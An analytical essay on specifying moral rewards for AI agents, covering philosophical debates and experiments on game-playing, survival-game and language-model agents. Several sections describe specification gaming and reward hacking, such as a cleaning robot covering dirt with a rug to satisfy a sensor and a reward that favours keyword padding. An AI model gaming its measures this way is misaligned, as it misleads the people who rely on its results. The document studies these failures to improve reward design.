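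Opponents of utilitarianism can also make this argument against the intuition in favour of adding up welfare. They can say it is unreliable because it ignores a fact that matters morally, that people are separate individuals and a gain to one does not compensate another for a loss.

Greene (2010), in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, answers with an example about juries. Researchers have found that a defendant's race affects jurors' decisions in capital cases. To conclude from this that some decisions are unfair, we need the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant. But someone who holds that premise still needs the research to learn that juries violate it. Greene also cites a 2009 experiment that identified "personal force", roughly the difference between pushing someone directly and harming them with a switch, as one influence on trolley judgements.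 Doubts about whether pushing the stranger off the footbridge would save the five explained only about 10% of the difference in judgements between the switch and footbridge cases.

The jury example shows that psychological evidence can matter in a moral argument, but it does not rebut the charge that the opposing intuition is unreliable too. Some of the early evidence was also weaker than Singer supposed. He relied partly on a finding that people who approved of pushing took longer to decide, as if they were reasoning their way past an emotion. Greene and colleagues later found no reliable difference after removing some unsuitable cases. In a newer experiment, a distracting task slowed utilitarian judgements but not non-utilitarian ones. This suggests that utilitarian judgements take more deliberate thought, but not that they are correct.

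In reply to the charge that principles also rest on intuitions, Singer suggests that the belief that five deaths are worse than one may be a "rational intuition", closer to an axiom than to a gut feeling. He compares this belief to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than another's, and argues that evolution is unlikely to have produced it, since natural selection does not favour general concern for strangers. Berker finds this hard to believe, because the human capacity for abstract reasoning presumably evolved too.

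Even if Sidgwick's principle is an axiom, it does not select "near only", because giving every patient an equal share of the nurse's time also treats them as equally important. To derive a welfare sum from equal importance, a designer must also assume that a large enough gain to one patient can make up for another patient's loss, which the objectors may deny.

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, restates the case for certain forms of consequentialism, theories that judge actions by their results, adding that people should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises the idea of unfamiliarity behind this claim. If the claim is right, it matters for trained agents, which can find strategies that nobody has seen before. Go players misjudged AlphaGo's 37th move largely because it was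 unfamiliar. But people have always had to divide scarce help among neighbours, so the claim gives little reason to dismiss objections to the rota.

### Adjusting the rule and the judgement to each other

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), proposed a method that gives neither the rule nor the intuition automatic priority. Singer, who rejects the method, describes it as modelled on the testing of scientific theories. People start with their considered moral judgements and look for a plausible theory that fits them. Where the two conflict, they change the theory or give up the judgement, depending on which they find harder to abandon. They continue until theory and judgements agree, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

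The method assumes that considered judgements are evidence about what people ought to do, that any of them may be mistaken, and that a principle can be plausible enough to outweigh some of them. When people reject a strategy that is optimal under the rule, their judgement counts against the rule but need not overturn it, just as a physicist would not discard a successful theory because of one unexpected measurement.

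For the rota, the method might begin with the rule "produce as much health as possible" and the judgement "the distant patient should not be left with nothing". Someone confident of the judgement could add a guarantee of two hours' care for every patient. The revised rule selects the two-hour rota, which produces more health than equal shares. The next step is to try the new rule on other cases. Suppose the distant patient gained only 0.01 units of health per hour. Two hours of visits would then produce 0.02 units and deprive the near patients of 6. Many people would think this a waste and might limit the guarantee to care that does appreciable good. Others might insist on the visits because they also value company and attention, which the original formula left out.

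Singer objects that moral judgements are not data. A scientific theory is meant to explain observations, but a moral theory is meant to establish what people should do, and the right answer might conflict with everything they now believe. People's judgements about suicide or abortion, for example, may come from a religion they no longer follow. Adjusting a theory to fit such judgements would only make inherited prejudices more consistent.

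The residents who wanted the nurse to visit their street before a poorer one illustrate the danger. If everyone taking part in the adjustment shares this view, they may settle on a tidy rule that gives that street priority.

Norman Daniels defends a "wide" version of reflective equilibrium that also considers arguments about where judgements come from, including debunking arguments. The residents would then have to consider whether they would accept the same priority if they lived in the poorer street, and whether they can defend it without mentioning who lives where. In a reply to Singer that Berker summarises, the philosopher Folke Tersman argues that wide reflective equilibrium can take account of evidence that some intuitions are unreliable.

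Singer does not object to a version of reflective equilibrium that lets people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but he considers it close to vacuous because judgements that can change so much hardly constrain the theory. This is a fair criticism of the method as a test of truth, since two careful groups could reach different equilibria. The method still has some content as a working procedure. A designer who follows it has to investigate why people reject a strategy before overriding them or changing the formula, and has to check any new formula against further cases.

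### Principles that people can accept

A designer might follow either approach, reach the correct moral theory and still lack the authority to impose it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes this the central problem. The argument has four steps:

1. People hold different moral beliefs, and many of these beliefs are reasonable.
2. Evidence and argument will not remove the disagreement, even if someone has found the true theory.
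3. Building a powerful system on one contested theory therefore imposes that theory on people who reject it, and could become a form of domination.
4. Designers should therefore look for principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair.

On this view, the objections to "near only" matter even if the welfare sum is correct, because showing that the objectors are mistaken would not by itself entitle the designer to overrule them. But Gabriel thinks that legitimacy may not be a concern for weaker systems, though it may well be for those that make decisions on a national or international scale. A program that plans one nurse's day therefore needs less public endorsement than one that allocates care across a country.

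Gabriel also points out that reinforcement learning may favour some moral theories for technical reasons. An agent that maximises a total over time can easily be set to maximise a sum of welfare, whereas rights are harder to specify and guarantee. This explains why a designer might choose a welfare sum, but it does not give the people affected a reason to accept that choice.

Gabriel discusses three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate. Some people defend them on religious grounds, others as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because they promote welfare. A right to basic health care would rule out "near only" but leave open which of the other two rotas to use. But rights to goods and services have less support around the world than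 rights not to be harmed.

Another approach, Rawls's "veil of ignorance", is to consider what principles people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. The table shows a simple version applied to the rota. Each chooser knows the options but not which of the three patients they will be. The two near patients share their hours equally.

| Rota | Health for each near patient | Health for the distant patient | Average health | Sum of the square roots |
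|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near only | 18 | 0 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Two hours to the distant patient | 15 | 2 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| Equal shares | 12 | 4 | 9.3 | 8.9 |

A chooser who wants the best average result picks "near only", while one who wants to protect whoever ends up worst off picks equal shares. Someone who thinks extra health matters less the more a patient already gains could add the square roots of the three gains, and would pick the two-hour rota. People behind the veil can't favour themselves, but they can still disagree about how to weigh a large gain against a small one. Gabriel tentatively suggests that choosers would oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out, which would count against "near only".

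Voting is the remaining approach. If every stakeholder can approve as many rotas as they like, the rota with equal shares wins. If only the three patients vote and each wants the most health for themselves, the two near patients outvote the distant one and choose "near only". The result therefore depends on who has a vote, and a fair count can leave someone with nothing.

Gabriel recognises this kind of problem. Some oppressive practices have wide support, and people in the past accepted serious injustices. People who have always had little may also learn to expect little, an effect known as adaptive preferences. A distant patient who has never seen a nurse might accept "near only", which would raise its acceptance rate without making it fairer.

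Those affected may have no voice. Gabriel cites a study by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found agreement on five principles, including fairness, privacy and transparency, but disagreement about what they meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. A rota designer who surveyed only people near the clinic would similarly miss the views of others affected.

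Gabriel responds by setting limits on harmful practices even where a society supports them, including everyone willing to cooperate, and avoiding tying AI too closely to present-day morality. These safeguards are sensible, but judging that a majority has accepted an injustice requires a standard of justice other than the majority's approval. The legitimacy argument also starts from the moral premise that people are free and equal. It reduces the moral questions a designer has to settle but doesn't eliminate them.

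### Whether any fixed rule is enough

Suppose that designers do find a rule that people accept. Spizzirri (2025), in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, argues that if the rule stays fixed, it will not be enough to keep an agent's behaviour in line with human values. The paper, which a revision of April 2026 retitled *The Specification Trap*, rests on three claims:

1. Facts about what people want do not establish what an agent ought to do. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap.
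2. Human values conflict, and there is no common scale on which to settle every conflict. This is value pluralism.
3. A rule written today will fit future circumstances badly, including circumstances that the agent itself creates. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem.

In the original version, Spizzirri concludes that a complete specification of human values appears impossible in principle, but that partial, repeatedly revised specifications can work in practice. The revision attributes the problem to "closure" rather than to specification itself. A system is closed if its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective are both fixed. Spizzirri thinks closed rules can be adequate for tools but become increasingly unsafe as systems grow more capable and autonomous. A scheduler would count as a tool if a manager had to approve its rotas.

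The is–ought gap does little to support this conclusion. Because of the gap, engineers cannot justify a reward model merely by reporting which answers people preferred. A designer who writes "no patient may go without care" is openly stating a moral premise, as Greene does when he says juries should ignore race. The gap also applies to a system that keeps revising its values, since newer facts about people's preferences are still only facts. Spizzirri accepts that an open system would not close the gap.

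Value pluralism doesn't show that fixed rules are worse than changing ones either. An open system still has to send the nurse to someone, which gives one consideration more weight than another. Spizzirri concedes this too, but replies that an open system can revise the weighting. That is an advantage only if the original weighting was wrong or has become outdated.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about change. Suppose the clinic introduces video consultations. A rule that guarantees two hours of visits would continue to pay for travel, even if the distant patient could get better care by video. But a fixed rule becomes dangerous only if the mismatch is serious and the designers cannot correct it in time.

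Spizzirri answers that ordinary updating only replaces one fixed target with another, and that a capable agent will exploit each target's flaws faster than people can repair them. Spizzirri describes this prediction about relative speed as an empirical wager. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an agent sacrifices whatever its formula omits, partly supports the prediction. But in that model, regularly replacing the formula solves the problem if the agent holds the omitted values constant, so a series of fixed rules can be enough under some conditions.

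Spizzirri also cites the proof that no fixed number of trials is enough to learn certain never-ending rules. This is true even if the environment and people's values never change, so it is weak evidence for a claim about values going out of date.

The proposed alternative is a system whose values develop through continuing interaction with people. Such a system could drift away from human values or learn its values from someone trying to manipulate it, so people would have to monitor it and would need a standard for telling healthy development from drift. If that standard were fixed, the original problem would return. Spizzirri leaves this unresolved. A more modest option for the clinic is to keep a written rule, review it whenever services change, and give the distant patient a way to request a review.

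## Experiments with agents trained on coded moral rewards

Researchers have trained agents on written moral rules, mostly in small games where they can work out the best strategy under a rule by hand and compare it with what the agent learned. The comparison helps them decide how to correct an unwelcome strategy. Better training may be enough if the agent has failed to learn the rule, but if the strategy is optimal under the rule, further training will only make the agent better at it.

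### A language model in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma, a small Google language model with two billion parameters, to play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They had already studied moral rewards in games between reinforcement learning agents in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivation, according to their conference slides, is that learning agents in such games will most likely end up defecting against each other, whereas humans manage to cooperate, with moral values and norms playing a key role.

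The payoffs differ slightly from those in their earlier paper on hybrid approaches. The agent's points come first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each prompt contained this table, both players' previous moves, and an instruction to choose between two labels, "action1" and "action2". It did not use the words "cooperate" or "defect". It also included an instruction to choose the action that would earn the most points possible, so the moral rewards sometimes trained the model to ignore that instruction.

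The researchers compared four rewards:

- the agent's own points
- both players' points added together, which is a utilitarian reward
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise
- the agent's own points combined with that penalty

The agent lost 6 points for any answer other than the two labels. The main runs lasted 1,000 episodes. In some, the partner was tit-for-tat, a simple program that copies the agent's previous move. In others, it was a second language model learning at the same time. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results. They left out occasional runs in which the agent never gave a valid answer, about one in six of the early runs.

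The table compares the best strategy for an agent that looks only at the current round with what the model learned against tit-for-tat.

| Reward | Best strategy for a single round | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | Always defect | Defection |
| Total points | Always cooperate | Mutual cooperation |
| Norm penalty | Cooperate after a cooperation; either move after a defection | Kept the norm nearly 100% of the time and favoured cooperation generally |
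| Own points and norm penalty | Copy the partner's last move | Kept the norm and cooperated about half the time |

The second column follows from the payoffs. Defecting always gains the agent 1 point in that round (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0) and lowers the partner's score by 3. The two players' total is therefore 2 points higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects. With the combined reward, a penalty of 3 outweighs the 1-point gain, but the penalty applies only when the partner has just cooperated.

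Over many rounds, the selfish agent's strategy was not even good for the agent. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 points per round, while one that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Cooperation earns more in the long run if

3 / (1 − γ) > 4 + γ / (1 − γ)

which is true whenever γ, the weight on the next round's reward, is above one third. Tennant and colleagues describe defection here as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Over repeated rounds, that could only be so for an agent that gives the future little weight. A likely explanation is that training credited each move with the points from that round and not with its effect on the partner's next move. If so, a designer who saw this agent defect and blamed the reward for it would be partly wrong.

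The two moral rewards also changed agents that had already learned to be selfish. Models were trained for 500 episodes with their own points as the reward, then for another 500 with a moral reward. They became more cooperative, but by the end of training they were still less cooperative than models trained on moral rewards from the start. In later tests, the two groups of models played similarly.

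### What the two moral rewards permit

As with the earlier payoffs, the welfare sum is higher when the agent cooperates, even with a partner who defects in every round. Here the total is 4 if the agent cooperates and 2 if it defects, so the optimal strategy is to always cooperate and earn nothing. After 100 rounds the defector has 400 points and the agent has none, whereas mutual defection would have given them 100 each. More training would not correct this, because the formula gives the defector's gains the same weight as anyone else's.

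The norm penalty has the opposite weakness. Against an opponent that always defects, the agent can never break the rule against defecting on a cooperator. Every strategy therefore scores 0, the highest possible score, and the reward doesn't favor any of them. Two agents trained on this norm could also defect against each other forever. Neither would be penalized, although together they would earn only 2 points a round, the lowest total in the game.

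The norm allows a kind of exploitation because it depends on the partner's previous move, not the current one. This can happen when two agents each copy the other's last move and the first round pairs a cooperator with a defector.

| Round | First agent | Second agent | Points | Norm broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 4 | – |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 4, 0 | No |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 4 | No |
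| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 4, 0 | No |

In every round from the second on, one agent defects against a cooperating partner, but neither is penalized because the partner's previous move was always a defection. Each averages 2 points when both could have had 3. The model trained on the combined reward cooperated about half the time without breaking the norm. That is consistent with this pattern, but a mixture of games in which both agents always cooperate and games in which both always defect would produce the same average.

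The model trained on the norm alone cooperated more than the norm required, which may be partly because its partner played tit-for-tat. If an agent obeys the norm and chooses at random whenever its partner has just defected, it and a tit-for-tat partner will eventually both cooperate in the same round, and from then on the norm requires the agent to keep cooperating. The same agent might have behaved differently with another partner.

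*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* has appendix charts of training against an opponent that always defects, but its text gives no results for those runs. Tests against a partner that moved at random provide an indirect comparison. After the partner defected, the utilitarian model still cooperated, as the welfare sum requires. The model trained on the norm mostly defected, so its general tendency to cooperate during training had largely disappeared in the one situation where the norm allows either move.

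People would probably not play like the utilitarian model. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) compared Llama2, Llama3 and GPT3.5 with human players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Llama2 and GPT3.5 were more cooperative than humans and forgave partners who defected less than 30% of the time, but all three models favoured cooperation only when defections were rare. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested whether language models treat a partner's wrongdoing as a reason to do wrong themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adjusted its behaviour strongly to a constant defector, while DeepSeek-R1 defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever its opponent did. None of these models was trained on a coded moral reward. Endless cooperation with a defector is therefore unusual for both language models and people, though some people might still approve of it.

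### An agent that learned to cooperate instead of maximising welfare

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that maximises total points behaves the same as one that always cooperates. To tell them apart, Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other games, using the new labels "action3" and "action4". The table gives the total points for both players, calculated from the payoffs in the prompts. The last two columns assume that the random partner picks each action half the time.

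| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average if the agent always cooperates | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

"Cooperate" and "defect" are only names for the two actions here. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players need to make the same choice. In Defective Coordination, each player gets 4 points if both "defect" but only 1 if both "cooperate", so defecting isn't a betrayal.

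The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in every game. In Defective Coordination this was a clear mistake by the standard of its own reward, since it could expect a total of 1 point per round when 4 were possible. Defecting gives a higher welfare sum in this game, so the error came from what the model had learned, not from the reward.

The model's poor results in some other games are less informative, because even a perfect utilitarian would have shown "moral regret" in them. The researchers defined moral regret as the gap between the highest moral reward possible in a game and the reward the agent received. Against a random partner, any strategy in Bach or Stravinsky gets only half the maximum on average, and even the best strategy in Stag Hunt averages 5.5 out of 8.

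Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on the Prisoner's Dilemma gave the model a general bias towards cooperating, or that it could not take its partner's previous move into account. In another of their tests, swapping the meanings of "action1" and "action2" changed the model's behaviour, because it had attached meanings to the labels themselves and could not reason with those meanings reversed. The new labels may not have removed this problem. Cooperation had the lower number both in training (action1) and in the tests (action3), so a model that had learned to pick the lower number would have appeared to apply its moral training to new games. The researchers randomised the order of the labels in the prompt, but that doesn't rule this out. The trained models also tended to choose in their usual pattern when a prompt mentioned a game but gave no payoffs.

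The model trained on the norm did better by its own standard. It almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the five games, and since its choice depended on the partner's last move, it can't have been relying on the numbers alone. The norm was also easier to transfer because obeying it requires no knowledge of the payoffs. The researchers also point out that a utilitarian reward requires the designer to know or estimate what both players receive, while the norm requires only a record of the partner's last move.

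The utilitarian model followed the norm about as well as the model trained on it, because an agent that always cooperates cannot break a rule against defecting. Counting violations alone would not have shown the difference between the two models.

### Limits on harm in a survival game

The Prisoner's Dilemma offers two actions and a handful of strategies. Singh and colleagues trained agents in the much larger world of Craftax, where the player gathers resources, makes tools and tries to survive. They added three moral rules, each meant to conflict with the game score:

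- **No Killing:** the agent must not kill harmless creatures such as cows, although they are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
- **Sustainability:** the agent may harvest at most 8 units of wood per episode.
- **Proportional Force:** the agent must not kill a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

They tried four training methods. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation and, in some versions, ends the episode after one violation or after four. Another is a weighted sum of the game score and the penalty. An adaptive constraint raises the penalty when the average number of violations is above a target and lowers it when the average is below. The last method scores each episode as a whole. For a budget of one violation, its formula is

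u = σ( 12 × (1.5 − v) ) × R − v

Here R is the game score, v is the number of violations, and σ, the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, acts as a gate. With a game score of 34 and one violation, the gate is almost fully open and u is about 32.9. With two violations, the gate is almost shut, u drops to about −1.9, and no amount of extra game score can make up for the second violation.

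The study comprised 183 training runs of a billion steps each. An agent with no moral rule scored about 37 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Agents trained to avoid nearly all killing scored about 31, roughly 16% lower, whichever method the researchers used. Average score and average violations did not distinguish the four methods, as the mathematics of weighted sums and averages predicts. The methods differed in their worst episodes. The table shows three agents with similar scores under the No Killing rule.

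| | Per-episode score | Adaptive constraint | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set in training | 1 per episode | 0.5 on average | None |
| Average game score | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Episodes with more than one kill | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent was best at staying within one kill per episode, as expected, because it was the only one instructed to do so. The adaptive constraint came close, even though its limit applied only to the average. The weighted-sum agent's weight of 0.1 reduced the 10-point penalty to one point, while Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill was worth about 2.5 points of game score. Killing therefore increased its total reward, so its results depended on the weight the researchers chose as well as the method. A similar agent with a heavier weight scored 32.9 and averaged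 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes.

The per-episode agent had a running total of its violations, which could have explained its advantage. To test this, Singh and colleagues gave the same information to agents trained on a weighted sum. These did no better than ordinary weighted-sum agents, so the advantage came from the objective.

The gap was larger for Sustainability. The per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, against 3.73 for the adaptive constraint at a similar score. This evidence is weaker, because the agent had little incentive to use its budget and one of the runs collapsed. The Proportional Force rule was barely tested, because even an agent without it hardly ever attacked from a distance. The rule was also badly defined, since it treats killing a distant archer as unprovoked even when the archer is shooting at the agent.

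With a budget of one kill, the agent killed a creature in about half of its episodes. Someone who thinks that killing harmless animals is always wrong would object to this agent, even though it followed its rule almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues' zero-tolerance version would suit that person better, though it scored about 3 points lower in the game. Game score gave no reason to allow more than one kill. When the researchers allowed two or four, the worst episodes became worse and the average score did not rise.

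Singh and colleagues also fitted a learned reward to pairs of episodes, using their own written rule instead of human raters to label the better episode in each pair. The learned reward worked well where the examples included many violations. For Proportional Force, no example had more than one violation, and the learned reward was unreliable for episodes with more. At a game score of 40, it gave −26.2 to an episode with one violation and −21.9 to an episode with three, so the worse episode scored higher. The written rule avoids this problem because it defines the score for any number of violations. Human comparisons could leave the same kind of gap if raters never saw serious misconduct.

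### Duties taught by a simulated judge

Each agent in Craftax had one rule. Dargasz's package-delivering agent has two duties. It must not push people off the bridge, and it must rescue anyone who falls into the river. The agent keeps an explicit list of reasons, such as "someone is in the water, so rescue them". A simulated moral judge corrects the list and teaches the agent which duty takes priority. Separate neural networks, each with its own reward or training signal, learn how to deliver the package, how to rescue people and which moves would push someone.

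In the main test, the judge trained the agent to put rescue first. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent delivered the package in every one and completed a rescue in all 631 in which someone was in the water. It pushed people off the bridge in 44 episodes, the same 44 in which it detected a conflict between the duties.

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent on a weighted sum of rewards for delivery, rescue and not pushing. That agent completed a rescue in all 874 episodes that called for one and pushed nobody. It learned that it could wait a moment for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the drowning person in time. It also learned where one person regularly fell in, and went there to wait for the fall instead of delivering its package. This partly explains why it carried out more rescues than the reason-based agent, which often finished its delivery before anyone was in danger.

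Waiting for someone to fall into a river is an odd way to protect them, but the simulated agent could not shout a warning or lead the person away, as a human would. The strategy was excellent in the simulation, and people might well accept it once they understood it. It would be unreliable elsewhere because real people do not fall in at the same place every time.

The comparison agent also behaved strangely when Dargasz placed it next to the delivery point in a different version of the environment. It walked around the point to carry out a rescue first. Completing the delivery ended the episode, so the agent would have lost the rescue reward by delivering early. A designer could remove this behavior by letting the episode continue after the delivery, without changing either duty.

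Even when the reason-based agent had the right list of duties, its behaviour did not always satisfy the judge. Its training penalised only actual pushes, so it learned to step onto the bridge while someone was there, without pushing them. The judge expected it to stay off. The judge also expected it to save whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network was rewarded only once the water was empty, so the agent saved the nearest person first. That may well be the better policy, so a disagreement with the judge does not automatically show that the agent was wrong.

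A designer might naturally give a point for each rescue, but an agent could then do something much worse and push people into the river to earn points for pulling them out. Dargasz predicts that this would be likely and designed the reward to prevent it, so the experiments did not test the prediction. The agent gets the reward only when nobody is left in the water, and the training episode ends at that moment, so pushing in another person only delays the reward.

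The fixed order of duties caused problems when Dargasz made the outcomes uncertain. In 1,000 tests that each began with the two duties in conflict, a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person on the bridge into the water, and a drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step. The agent pushed someone in 456 times and reached the drowning person in time 761 times. When Dargasz raised the chance of dying to 30% per step, the agent still pushed people in 450 times but made only 413 rescues. Dargasz argues that the agent's priority remained justifiable because the judge who taught it did not know the probabilities. That defence is hard to maintain once someone has seen the results. Dargasz accepts that the figures might provoke resentment and that a judge could use them to reconsider the priority.

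Dargasz also suggests that, in general, a reward computed from temporal logic might let an agent find more effective ways to fulfil a duty than any human has in mind, while a reward learned from the judge would keep the agent closer to what the judge expects.

Neufeld and colleagues used an older approach, a normative supervisor that blocks forbidden actions without changing the reward. They tested it on Pac-Man, with norms against eating ghosts. The supervisor can make an existing agent follow new norms without retraining, but the agent may then have no workable plan. Neufeld and colleagues encountered this problem, and Dargasz reproduced it with an agent that had learned to deliver packages over a bridge on which someone was standing. When Dargasz switched on a shield against pushing, the agent kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. A second agent,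 trained with the shield on from the start, used another bridge and delivered every package. Neither agent pushed anyone, so both would have scored perfectly on a count of violations.

### Rewarding moral vocabulary

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a language model on 680 written dilemmas from an existing collection. Each dilemma offers two actions, and human annotators had disagreed about which was right. The researchers asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to choose an action in each dilemma three times, reasoning as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (who judges actions by duties and prohibitions) and as a virtue ethicist (who asks what a person of good character would do). They used its choices as the correct answers for training. The reward program is simple, but the moral content comes from one model's interpretation of three ethical traditions.

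In one scenario, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two are to refuse. The laws of war forbid killing people too badly wounded to fight, and many utilitarians would support that prohibition because of its long-term benefits. A model trained on the utilitarian label would still earn the highest reward for killing him.

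The reward has two parts. The model gets 3 points if its decision matches the label, loses 1 if it doesn't, and loses 3 if its decision is unclear. It also gets 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that appears on a list of words typical of the chosen framework, up to 2 points, so seven such words are enough to earn the maximum.

| Decision | No listed words | Seven or more listed words |
|---|---|---|
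| Matches the label | 3 | 5 |
| Contradicts the label | −1 | 1 |
| Unclear | −3 | −1 |

An and Du argue that the cap on keyword points prevents superficial alignment, by which they mean reasoning that uses the right words but reaches the wrong decision. The table partly supports them, since a wrong decision full of keywords earns less than a right one with none. But any answer with the right decision and seven keywords earns the highest reward, even if the keywords aren't part of a real argument.

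The training method weakens the cap further. It generates four answers to each scenario and compares their rewards. Suppose all four make the wrong decision, and only one contains seven keywords. That answer scores 1, the others score −1, and the average is −0.5. Because the keyword-filled answer scores above the average, training will make answers like it more likely, even though its decision is wrong. When all four decisions are right, the rewards again differ only because of the keywords. An and Du do not report that their model padded its answers this way, but the reward would encourage it.

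The penalty for an unclear decision also favours guessing. A model that picks an action at random gets an average of 1 point before keywords are scored, while a model that declines to choose loses 3. In a scenario where a terminally ill parent asks for help to die, many people would accept an adviser who asked for more information or refused to decide for them, but this reward gives that response the lowest score.

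An and Du tested the model on 50 dilemmas it had not seen in training. They converted its agreement with the three frameworks into scores that add up to 1. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. These scores exaggerate differences, so 0.964 does not mean 96.4% of the decisions were utilitarian. The scores of 0.964 and 0.657 are also the highest reached at any point in training, and the deontological score declined after step 75 of 150. Training on virtue ethics lowered the virtue score from its starting value of 0.586. An and Du suggest that the model's existing preference for virtue ethics made further training ineffective, but a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

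For the utilitarian framework at least, the model learned to make the decisions that Claude Sonnet 4 would label utilitarian, and this carried over to new dilemmas. The test labels also came from Claude Sonnet 4, so the tests could not show whether utilitarian philosophers, or anyone affected by the decisions, would agree with them.

### What a small world can establish

One counterexample is enough to show that a rule can have an unwelcome optimum. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives one with no moral content, set on a grid of 25 squares. A cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty. Osei first wrote two policies by hand. The one that hid the dirt had an average sensor score of 24.0 and the one that binned it had 23.9, so the score barely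 distinguished hiding dirt from removing it. A robot trained on the sensor score reached 23 by covering two pieces of dirt and put nothing in the bin.

When two strategies earn nearly the same reward, an agent may learn whichever is easier to find. Covering dirt takes one action, while binning it takes several. Osei added a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, and demonstrations of honest cleaning. The new robot covered nothing and binned two of the four pieces, with the same sensor score of 23. Osei claims only that this happened on the one layout used in training. One layout is enough to show that the sensor reward can produce the problem, but not to show how common it would be in real buildings.

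Osei could also be certain that the first robot had failed, because the true goal was part of the program. The moral experiments have no such goal to check against. It follows from the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma that a welfare sum can require an agent to give a defector everything, but not that people would object. Nobody affected by the agents' behaviour judged it in any of these studies. The partners in the games were programs, Dargasz's moral judge was a set of rules, and An and Du's labels came from a language model. Human raters did take part in an experiment with simulated vehicles that mixed their feedback with a coded reward.

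Whether people reject a strategy may depend on facts that a payoff table leaves out. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent keeps paying a supplier who never delivers, because the supplier gains more from the money than the company loses. The company's owners would almost certainly switch the agent off. A parent who keeps helping an ungrateful adult child might face the same payoffs, 0 for the parent and 4 for the child, and still want to help.

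## Economic games that compare written welfare goals with people's votes

Economists often test rules by paying people to play games under them, so that the players have a stake in the outcome. Two research programmes have used such games to study rules designed by an AI. The software company Salesforce trained an AI to set taxes that maximise social welfare as defined by a written formula, and DeepMind trained one to share out money in the way that would win the most votes. Both programmes belong to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of machine learning in this field, including for auctions and taxes.

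### Equality times productivity

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulated economy in which four workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The least skilled worker earns about 11 coins per house and the most skilled about 22. A separate agent, the planner, sets income tax rates and shares the revenue equally among the workers. It tries to maximise

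welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins the workers hold. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For N workers it works out as

equality = 1 − (sum of the gaps between every pair of workers) / ((N − 1) × total coins)

This is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. The table applies the formula to three invented outcomes.

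| Coins held by the four workers | Total | Equality | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 140 | 200 | 0.33 | 67 |
| 10, 20, 30, 240 | 300 | 0.22 | 67 |
| 30, 35, 40, 75 | 180 | 0.74 | 133 |

Between the first row and the second, the richest worker gains 100 coins and the score stays the same, because the fall in equality exactly cancels the rise in the total. This always happens. If a, b and c are the holdings of the three poorer workers, starting with the poorest, the formula simplifies to

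welfare = 2a + (4/3)b + (2/3)c

The richest worker's coins do not count directly, so they matter only if some of them reach the other workers through taxes or trade. The word "productivity" in the original formula might wrongly suggest that everyone's earnings count.

Training has two levels. On the inner level, each worker learns to maximise its own satisfaction, which rises with its coins and falls with its effort. On the outer level, the planner learns which tax rates produce the most welfare, given how the workers respond. It sets a rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods. It can observe what the workers earn and own, but not their skill or effort.

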